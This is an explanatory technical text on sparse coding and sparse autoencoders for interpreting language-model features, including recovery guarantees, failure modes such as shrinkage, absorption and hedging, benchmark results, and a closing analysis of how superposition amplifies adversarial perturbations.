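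Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable purpose. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short descriptions of what those places had in common. To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied. The description passed only if this recovered at least 75 percent of the weight's effect on the loss and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. They also rejected descriptions that applied to more than half of the text.

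On new text, 15.0 percent of the sampled non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. In a 2026 model by Drori, which combines a sparse core with a dense output layer, 9.6 percent passed, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same architecture. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 0.4 percent passed. Weight sparsity seems to make individual weights much easier to describe, but most non-zero weights still fail the test. A weight that fails may serve several features in superposition, or its purpose may just be too complicated for a short description.

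## Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

An L1 penalty can also help find features without changing the network that stores them. Researchers train the network as usual, record the activations of one layer, and look for a set of overlapping directions such that each recorded vector is a sum of only a few. The penalty applies to the coefficients of these sums rather than to the network, so the network keeps all its features and loses no performance.

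### Sparse coding

Someone studying a real network knows only h in the equation h = Wx. Sparse coding assumes that each h is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, called a dictionary, with more directions than the space has dimensions. Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied such codes in 1997 as a strategy the visual cortex might use, and Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the different meanings of a word.

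The problem is already difficult when the dictionary W is known. With 100 directions in 20 dimensions, h provides 20 equations for 100 unknown feature values, so infinitely many combinations of values fit it exactly. If the features are sparse, a reasonable choice is the combination with the fewest active features:

minimise ‖x‖₀ subject to Wx = h

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of nonzero values directly, because that number stays the same when a value shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001 and drops by one only when the value reaches zero. The alternative is to try sets of directions one by one, but there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 directions out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10. Dragotti and Lu (2013), in *On Sparse Representation in Fourier and Local Bases*, note that finding the smallest set is NP-hard for general dictionaries, so no known method is fast in every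 case.

The usual approach, called basis pursuit, is to minimise the L1 norm instead, which takes a manageable amount of computation. The L1 norm is convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two vectors is never larger than the average of its values at the two vectors. Any local minimum a search finds is therefore also a global minimum. The L0 norm is not convex, since it is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 2 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where the L1 norm is still 1.

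### Why L1 produces zeros

The squared L2 norm is also convex, so convexity alone would not make the L1 norm a good substitute. To compare the two norms, suppose that two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and 2, and that h = 2. The feature values must then satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. This line crosses the axes at (2, 0) and (0, 1), the only two solutions with a single active feature.

Points with the same L1 norm form a diamond around the origin, with its corners on the axes. As the diamond grows from the origin, it first touches the line at a corner, (0, 1), so the solution with the smallest L1 norm has one active feature. Points with the same L2 norm form a circle, which has no corners. A growing circle first touches the line at the point nearest the origin, (0.4, 0.8), where both features are active. That point has a smaller L2 norm than (0, 1), about 0.89 compared with 1, but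 a larger L1 norm, 1.2 compared with 1.

The L1 penalty is lower for (0, 1) than for the equally sparse (2, 0) only because the second feature has a longer direction and so needs a smaller value to produce the same h. For a fair comparison, all directions should have the same length.

The same difference appears when the solution only has to fit h approximately. Suppose one feature's direction has length one, and its dot product with h is a positive number a. With an L1 penalty, the best value x minimises (a − x)² + λ|x|, which gives a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With a squared penalty, λx², the best value is a/(1 + λ), which is never zero. If λ = 0.2, the L1 penalty turns a weak signal of 0.08 into exactly 0, while the squared penalty leaves 0.067. The L1 penalty also lowers a strong signal from 1 to 0.9, a side effect called shrinkage.

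### When L1 finds the right features

A sparse solution can be wrong. In the triangle of three directions in a plane, features 1 and 2 active at strength 1 give h = W₁ + W₂, which equals −W₃ because the three directions add up to zero. If feature values can be negative, minimising the L1 norm chooses x = (0, 0, −1), with norm 1, over the true (1, 1, 0), with norm 2. If values can't be negative, every solution has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0, and the norm is smallest at t = 0, which is the correct answer. Reading along the three directions with a ReLU gave only 1/2 for each of the two active features.

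A classical guarantee states when L1 minimisation cannot fail, even with negative values. Let all directions have length one, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring signs. This quantity is called the mutual coherence of the dictionary. L1 minimisation recovers any x with k active features if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits David Donoho, Michael Elad and others with a uniqueness theorem, based on μ, that ensures no other solution is as sparse.

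The argument for L1 recovery is short. Suppose that x + δ explains h as well as the true x does, so that Wδ = 0. Taking the dot product with Wᵢ shows that δᵢ must cancel the interference from all the other changes:

δᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)δⱼ

No overlap exceeds μ, so |δᵢ| is at most μ(‖δ‖₁ − |δᵢ|), which rearranges to

|δᵢ| ≤ ‖δ‖₁ × μ/(1 + μ)

So no single feature can account for more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total change. If k satisfies the condition, the k active features together account for less than half of it. The rest of the change is to inactive features, and it raises the L1 norm because those features start at zero. Changes to active features can lower the norm by at most their total size, so x + δ has a larger norm than x.

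For 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least about 0.20. Each feature can then account for about a sixth of the change, two features for a third, and three for about half, which is slightly too much. The guarantee therefore covers at most two active features, even with the best possible dictionary of this size.

*The Sparsity Gap* (2010) points out that in m dimensions, μ cannot be much smaller than 1/√m once there are at least twice as many directions as dimensions. The guaranteed k therefore grows only with √m. With 512 dimensions and a very large dictionary, the guaranteed k is at most 11.

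This is a worst-case guarantee that holds for every set of k features and every combination of strengths, and it uses a single number to describe the whole dictionary. L1 minimisation often succeeds well beyond this limit, and knowing more about the dictionary gives better guarantees. Dragotti and Lu report a limit of 0.91/μ, almost twice as high, for dictionaries made of two orthogonal bases. Shi and colleagues cite a guarantee for suitable random dictionaries that needs a width m proportional to k log(n/k), so the number of recoverable features grows almost in proportion to m.

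The method also tolerates some noise. According to *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019), if the true x is sparse enough and μ is small enough, the L1 solution stays close to x, at a distance that depends on k, μ and the size of the errors. This matters because the activations of real networks are unlikely to be exact sums of a few features.

### Learning the dictionary

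The guarantees so far assume that the investigator knows W. In a trained network, both the directions and the feature values are unknown, and the problem is no longer convex because these unknowns are multiplied together. For example, suppose a direction d and a value x are single numbers whose product must be 1. Both d = x = 1 and d = x = −1 are solutions, but their midpoint, d = x = 0, is not, because its product is 0.

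*On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) shows that L1 minimisation can recover both the dictionary and the feature values under essentially the same conditions as the classical guarantee, but only locally. The correct dictionary is better than nearby ones, but a search that starts far away may end at a different one.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately with the wrong dictionary. For example, a dictionary with one positive and one negative direction for each neuron can reproduce every possible activation vector exactly, but it contains no information about the features. Only sparsity can rule out such a dictionary, and it may not be enough to recover the true features. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues of cases in which the best sparse autoencoder can be calculated exactly. In those cases, the autoencoder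 recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns both a dictionary and a quick way to encode inputs with it. Researchers trained SAEs well before applying them to language models. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) traces the L1-penalized version to Coates and Ng (2011) and describes early SAEs that learned features such as edges directly from images.

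An SAE takes an activation vector h with m entries. Its encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives d numbers called latents:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

The researcher chooses d, usually larger than m, without knowing the true number of features. The ReLU keeps the latents from being negative and sets many of them to exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a sum of the columns of a matrix D, each multiplied by its latent:

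ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary, and c is a constant offset that some versions leave out. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to minimise the average, over many recorded activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Minimizing the squared error and the L1 penalty together trains the autoencoder to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping the total activity of its latents low. After training, each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and the corresponding latent is an estimate of the feature's strength.

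The penalty works only if the columns of D have a fixed length, normally one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the latents, as it could in a network with separate input and output weights. Fixing the length has no side effects in an SAE, because nothing else depends on it. Equal lengths also make the penalty apply equally to all directions, which it did not for directions 1 and 2 in the earlier example.

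The encoder is weaker than a full L1 search because it has to estimate all the latents in one step. In the triangle, the search recovers (1, 1, 0) when values cannot be negative, but no encoder of this form can exactly recover every feature on its own and every pair. Feature 1's row of E would have to be orthogonal to both W₂ and W₃ to give the correct value for feature 1 when either of the others is also active. Since the three directions add up to zero, that row would also be orthogonal to W₁ and could not detect feature 1.

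This weakness may be acceptable because a network's next layer, like an SAE's encoder, reads activations with a linear map and a simple nonlinear function. The next layer may therefore be unable to use a feature that only a long search can recover. Shi and colleagues trace this argument to 2023 work that applied SAEs to a one-layer language model. Nobody seems to have tested the argument directly.

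### The 2022 recovery test

An SAE might reach a low loss with a dictionary other than the true features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested whether SAEs find the true features, using synthetic activations whose features were known. They described the work in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the company Conjecture.

The researchers drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as features, two per dimension. On average, five features were active at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and some were active more often than others. The procedure was also meant to produce correlated features, but it correlated only their probabilities of being active, so whether one feature was active provided no information about whether another was. The researchers agreed when a reader pointed this out.

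They then trained an SAE with 512 latents on these vectors. To score it, they took the cosine similarity between each true direction and the most similar column of D, and averaged the results:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(Wᵢ, Dⱼ)

A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every true direction. A dictionary of the same size with random directions would score about 0.19.

The SAE recovered the features almost completely when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3 in the researchers' units. Their loss averaged both terms over their entries instead of adding them up, so in the formula above the range would be about 0.015 to 0.15. Too few latents were active at higher λ and too many at lower λ, where the SAE reconstructed the activations well without finding the features.

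The largest overlap between any two of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions is typically about 0.27. At that overlap, the classical guarantee covers recovery of only two active features, not the five used here, even with a known dictionary. The result shows that this worst-case guarantee can be quite pessimistic.

SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as features still recovered nearly all the features, and the score fell only slowly as the number of latents grew. But latents that match no feature don't lower the score. An SAE with 4,096 latents could include all 512 features and 3,584 meaningless directions and still score 1.

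Larger dictionaries also needed a larger λ, partly because the L1 term was divided by the number of latents. This choice, which Sharkey later called "pretty silly", weakened the penalty on each latent as the dictionary grew.

In a real network the true features are unknown, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for other signs that λ and d were well chosen. One sign was the appearance of dead latents, which are never active. In the synthetic test, these almost never occurred unless the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Another was a range of λ over which the reconstruction error stayed nearly constant before rising sharply. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that two are unlikely to agree unless both have found the true features.

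All three signs indicated roughly the right settings on the synthetic data, but they were much less clear on activations from a language model with 31 million parameters. The largest dictionary had about 100,000 latents and still no dead ones, and the average similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4. The report suggested, with many reservations, that the model might store more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained long enough. Other possible explanations in the report for the unclear results were noise in real activations, features that don't have a single consistent direction, and too little superposition in the synthetic data.

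More recent tests suggest that recovery depends heavily on the amount of superposition. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension. Two newer kinds of SAE, which do not use the standard L1 penalty, accounted for about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any column of the dictionary. When some features were much more frequent than others, 7 to 9 percent of the directions exceeded this threshold, and nearly all of them belonged to the most frequent features. Recovery also depended on the kind of SAE, since another kind recovered 99.9 percent of the directions when all features were equally frequent.

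### The first language-model results

Yun and colleagues used one form of dictionary learning on a language model's residual stream in 2021. Two groups applied another form, SAEs, to language models in 2023. SAEs were simple and took little enough compute to train on large numbers of activations.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Sharkey supervised the project, and a peer-reviewed version by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) appeared at ICLR. The paper's SAE used the same directions for the encoder and the decoder, as the ReLU output model does. Training it on 5 to 50 million activation vectors took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

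"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" measured how understandable its latents were by having GPT-4 describe each one from passages in which it was active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, a latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for parts of personal names scored 0.33, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

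On average, SAE latents scored well above individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4, the latents did about as well as independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions had similarly high scores, so an understandable latent is not in itself evidence of superposition, which requires more features than dimensions.

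Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. Removing a latent that was active on certain apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. In a larger test, the model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers replaced the values of some latents with those from a sentence that mentioned a different person. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to bring the output equally close to the other sentence's output. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage.

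The reconstructions lost considerable information, however. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

Choosing λ was also harder than in the synthetic test. As the researchers varied it, the number of active latents and the reconstruction error traded off smoothly, and no value stood out as the right one. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide the activations into sparse features, though they said confirming this would take many more experiments.

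The method worked less well on MLP layers, where many latents were dead. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active often enough to be scored, leaving fewer of them than neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder directions kept more latents alive.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a pattern of activity across neurons. That is about eight features per neuron, but researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so the number is not an estimate of how many features the layer contains.

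## Errors the L1 penalty introduces and the alternatives

The L1 penalty is meant to determine which latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are active, but it also lowers the values of the active ones. Several newer kinds of SAE avoid this error, but not the errors that come from favouring sparse explanations in general or from having fewer latents than features.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is easiest to calculate for a single active latent z, whose column has length one and a dot product of a with the activation vector h. The best z minimises

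½(z − a)² + λ|z|

The factor of ½ doubles the effect of λ compared with the earlier example, in which a signal of 1 came out as 0.9. For positive z, the slope of this expression is z − a + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ. This value is positive only if a > λ. Similarly, the best negative value is a + λ, which requires a < −λ. For any a in between, moving z away from zero in either direction raises the total, so the best value is zero. The solution is therefore max(|a| − λ, 0), with the sign of a. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so only the positive case applies.

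| Signal a | Result with L1, λ = 0.2 | Share of the signal lost | Result with a charge of 0.02 per active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The last column shows the results for a penalty that counts active latents, as the L0 norm does. Setting z to zero then adds an error of a²/2 to the loss, while keeping it active adds a penalty of 0.02 whatever its value. The latent therefore stays active at full strength if a is above 0.2. Both penalties set the weakest signal to zero, but only L1 shrinks the others, so the shrinkage comes from L1 and not from sparsity.

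Correcting the values afterwards is difficult. Multiplying every latent by 1.25 restores the strongest signal to 1.0 but leaves the middle one at 0.125 instead of 0.3. Adding 0.2 to each active latent works when only one is active. But if two are active and their columns have a cosine similarity of c, each loses λ/(1 + c), which is 0.13 for c = 0.5 and 0.4 for c = −0.5, the cosine similarity between any two features in the triangle of three.

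### Dead latents

Suppose a latent has a bias of −1, and the dot product of its encoder row with any activation vector is at most 0.9. The input to its ReLU is then at most −0.1, so the latent is always zero, and it stays zero if its weights change slightly. Such a change affects neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty, so gradient descent leaves the latent dead.

An L1 penalty can make latents go dead because it lowers each latent whenever it is active. But SAEs without the penalty have dead latents too. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) trained SAEs that keep only the largest latents on each input, so a latent that is never among the largest gets no training signal. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died, meaning they were inactive for 10 million tokens. An Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents had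 only 12 million live ones.

Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7 percent in an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4. They initialized the encoder rows to equal the decoder columns, and added a loss term that gives dead latents a gradient again by training them to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

### Splitting and absorption

A sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose every text about an animal is about either a dog or a bird, and the features "animal", "dog" and "bird" have orthogonal directions A, D and B of length one. Each activation vector is then A + D or A + B. With the true dictionary, two latents are active at strength 1, so the L0 and L1 norms are both 2. A dictionary with one column along A + D and another along A + B needs only one latent, at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly,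 so an L0 or L1 penalty favours the second, which has no latent for "animal".

Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw it in their one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger dictionary had three, each for a different kind of base64 text. The narrower latents may correspond to real features, so splitting isn't necessarily an error. But the penalty favors splitting even if the network uses only the general feature.

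Feature absorption keeps the general latent, but the latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should. Suppose now that half of the animals are dogs and the rest have no specific feature, so the activation vector is A or A + D. The true dictionary needs two latents for a dog, while a dictionary with columns along A and A + D needs only one for any input. The "animal" latent then doesn't fire when the animal is a dog, because the dog latent has absorbed its signal. An SAE's encoder can easily do this, for example with a row equal to A − D, which gives 1 for the other animals and 0 for dogs.

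Chanin and colleagues found absorption in language models by studying the first letters of words. A latent for words beginning with S could fail to activate on "short", which had its own latent. Such a latent looks correct in nearly all the passages where it is active, so someone who reads only those passages will miss the words it fails on.

Absorption is not specific to the L1 penalty. The absorbing dictionary has a lower average L1 norm than the true one (1.21 instead of 1.5), but it also has a lower average L0 norm (1 instead of 1.5). Limiting the SAE to one active latent would favor the absorbing dictionary even more, since the true dictionary could then not reconstruct dogs exactly.

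### Hedging

Hedging can occur without a sparsity penalty. Suppose the SAE has only one latent to represent both "animal" and "dog", and half of the animals are dogs. If the latent's column is A, the reconstruction always lacks the dog signal, and the squared error averages 0.5 over inputs with an animal. The best column is 0.85A + 0.53D, which lowers the average to 0.19. The reconstruction then includes some dog signal for every animal, too much for other animals and too little for dogs.

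Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this problem hedging in 2025. It arises when an SAE has too few latents and the features it leaves out tend to occur with those it represents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found signs of hedging with synthetic activations that had four times as many features as the SAEs had latents. As they strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better but became slightly worse at detecting individual features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs for language models always to have fewer latents than there are true features, in which case hedging would be hard to avoid.

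### Choosing the sparsity level

An SAE with enough latents for all features can still learn the wrong directions if it activates too few or too many latents per input. Suppose "rain" and "wind" have orthogonal directions R and W of length one, and that a third of inputs contain only rain, a third only wind and a third both. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If the latents' directions are R and W, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so its squared error averages 0.33. Changing the wind latent's direction to 0.53R + 0.85W lowers the average to 0.13, but that latent then mixes rain with wind.

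If the SAE may use two latents on every input, the true dictionary has no error. A dictionary whose columns are turned ten degrees away from each other also has no error, because weighted sums of its columns can still produce R, W and R + W. This wrong dictionary uses both latents on every input, while the true one uses 4/3 on average, so only a limit on the average number of active latents would rule out the wrong one.

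Nobody knows the right setting for a language model. The recovery test by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge worked over roughly a tenfold range of the L1 coefficient λ, so the choice need not be exact. On real activations, however, no setting stood out. Different measures of quality can also favour different settings. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SAEs with more active latents detected more occurrences of each feature but also produced more false positives.

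### Replacing the L1 penalty

In a gated autoencoder, one part of the encoder, the gate, decides whether a latent is active, and another part estimates its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so an active latent can keep its full strength. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the developers, explained in a forum comment that a different penalty can replace L1. It multiplies each gate value by the length of the latent's column, so lengthening the columns does not provide a way around the penalty, and their lengths no longer need to be fixed.

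TopK autoencoders have no penalty. They keep the k largest latents on each input, set the rest to zero and minimise only the squared error. With k = 2, the signals 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1.0, 0.3 and 0. The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly, instead of searching for the λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the standard L1 autoencoder, by a margin that grew with the autoencoder's size, and about as well as a gated one.

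An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents and still reveal nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a column for every possible direction. Their own reconstructions were far from perfect, since replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of the 16-million-latent SAE raised the language-modelling loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

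TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, however many features are present. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one input can use more latents than another as long as the average is k. In the rain and wind example, BatchTopK could use two latents when both features are present and one otherwise, as the true dictionary does.

JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. A threshold of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as the penalty of 0.02 per active latent. Because the output jumps at the threshold, the number of active latents has no useful gradient, and training has to approximate one.

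All four methods can avoid shrinkage, but none of them removes the incentive for absorption, since the absorbing dictionary reconstructs just as well with fewer active latents. Matryoshka autoencoders penalize absorption by arranging the latents in nested groups, such as the first 128 and the first 512, and requiring each group to reconstruct the activations on its own. Suppose the smallest group contains the "animal" latent but not the "dog" latent. If the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs, the group has a squared error of 2 on every dog, compared with 1 if the latent is active.

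However, a small group is itself a narrow SAE, so training pushes it toward hedging. If it has only one latent for both animals and dogs, that latent's best column is again 0.85A + 0.53D. A Matryoshka autoencoder can therefore reduce absorption while increasing hedging in its general latents.

### Tests with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the difficult recovery test that Shi and colleagues describe, with 32 features per dimension. The SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and an average of 20 latents were active at a time, matching the true number of active features. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka failed. When the frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43 percent, still well above the others, although all four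 explained about 71 percent of the variance.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find other solutions. BatchTopK's flexibility, which helps in the rain and wind example, seems to have hurt here. The test was demanding, though. It had 100 dimensions, and for 20 active features out of 3,200, Guo and colleagues' formula gives about 100, up to a constant, as the width at which their toy model represents all features. But TopK's success with equally frequent features shows that the directions were recoverable.

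SynthSAEBench is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more frequent than others, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and matched each latent to the most similar true feature. They calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects.

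Matryoshka SAEs, the best kind, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, reached 0.974, so a linear readout could find the information in the activations. The SAEs fell short even though the data fully met the method's assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

The rankings of the different kinds of SAE are less certain. Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, but measured the cosine similarity between true directions and the closest learned ones. With 20 active latents, TopK scored highest at 0.64 and Matryoshka lowest at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used different scores and training settings, and did not include TopK. They also found that in one case, where the strength of each feature varied a great deal, the standard L1 autoencoder learned the most accurate directions of all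 the kinds they tested.

A more powerful encoder did not solve the problem. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. In SynthSAEBench, they reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved while recovery got worse, because the encoder was using accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations. A simple encoder misses some features that a longer search could find, but it has fewer ways to fit the data with the wrong ones.

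*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, by one of the benchmark's developers, describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better designs. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.97, and the average cosine similarity between matched true and learned directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was an encoder that refines its first estimate over a few steps, though more than three steps led to overfitting again. The developer suspects that part of the gain is specific to this one synthetic dataset. On language models, the new encoder seemed to fail at the step size that had worked on the benchmark, and the other results were too noisy to draw conclusions from.

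To rule out encoder errors, the developer also trained a decoder with 4,096 columns on the true feature values. Its columns still had an average similarity of only about 0.87 to the true directions. Hedging would produce this result, because the decoder reduces its error by mixing in some of the 12,288 features that have no latent.

### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs on real activations with versions whose training they had restricted. One version kept the decoder's columns at their random starting values, and another kept the encoder's directions at theirs. A third let the decoder's columns move only while their cosine similarity to their starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. If the usual evaluations measure whether an SAE has learned real features, these versions should score much worse.

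The comparison below uses BatchTopK autoencoders with about 74,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a property of the text, such as its language. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering the others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
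|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Columns near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random columns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The latents with columns near their random start were also almost as easy to describe as those of the fully trained SAE. A language model given a description of a latent correctly judged which passages would activate it 88 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these evaluations do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs.

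The result is striking, but "near" overstates a cosine similarity of 0.8. A column with that similarity to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore bring the columns much closer to the features than chance would, without matching any of them closely. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of 0.31, the scores for probing and causal editing fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

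Probing also depends on the encoder, which was trained freely in two of the three handicapped versions. The version with a fixed random encoder is therefore the better control for this evaluation, and it lost more than a third of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing. It may have kept the rest partly because it had so many latents, since a few of 74,000 random latents will track almost any property by chance.

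Across three layers of two language models, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the handicapped versions in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to real activations, where its handicapped versions also came close to the fully trained one.

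In a related experiment, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on these transformers, which had learned nothing from text, had latents about as easy to describe as those from trained transformers.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Korznikov and colleagues. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) comes closest. It is an audit of the evaluations, which Chanin describes as complementary to their work. The audit used SynthSAEBench to check whether SAEs with more accurate features get higher scores. Probing did reasonably well on this check but could not distinguish good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the average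 similarity between the SAEs' feature directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other common evaluations, which remove latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes, did much worse. On one of them, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends abandoning both. Causal editing and verbal descriptions could not be checked this way, because synthetic features have no meaning in language.

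Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka designs on a language model, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, including the original form of single-latent probing, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs.

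## How interference helps an attacker

On ordinary inputs, only a few features are active, so the interference they cause is usually small and partly cancels out. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that the interference adds up on one output.

### The gain of an attack

Suppose an attacker tries to raise output i of the ReLU output model, and ignore the ReLU and the bias for now. The outputs are then WᵀWx. If the attacker changes each input feature j by δⱼ, output i changes by

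Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)δⱼ

The numbers Wᵢ · Wⱼ form row i of the matrix WᵀW. Elhage and colleagues point out that without superposition the first row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only feature 1 can change output 1. With superposition, the row also has small entries, as in (1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, …), and each one lets the attacker change output 1 through another feature.

Let ε be the attacker's budget, the largest L2 norm that the whole change can have. The sum above is the dot product of row i and the vector of changes. For a fixed length, that product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best attack changes every feature in proportion to its entry in the row. Output i then changes by ε times the length of the row. This factor is the gain of the attack, and its square is

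Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

If feature i's direction has length one, this sum equals 1/Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the feature's dimensionality. The squared gain is therefore 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 2 for a feature in an antipodal pair, and 2.5 for one in a pentagon.

With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, D is 1/5, so the gain is √5, or about 2.24. If all the overlaps are about 0.2 in size, the best attack changes feature i by 0.45ε and each of the other 99 features by 0.09ε. The change to feature i raises that feature's output by 0.45ε, and the other 99 changes together raise it by another 1.79ε, about 80 percent of the total. A random change of the same length would typically move the output by only 0.22ε, because most of its false signals cancel.

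An attacker gains even more if the budget limits each change instead of their combined length, as is common in attacks on images. If every feature can change by at most ε, the best attack changes output i by ε times the sum of the absolute values in its row. In this example, the sum is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or about 21, compared with 1 without overlap.

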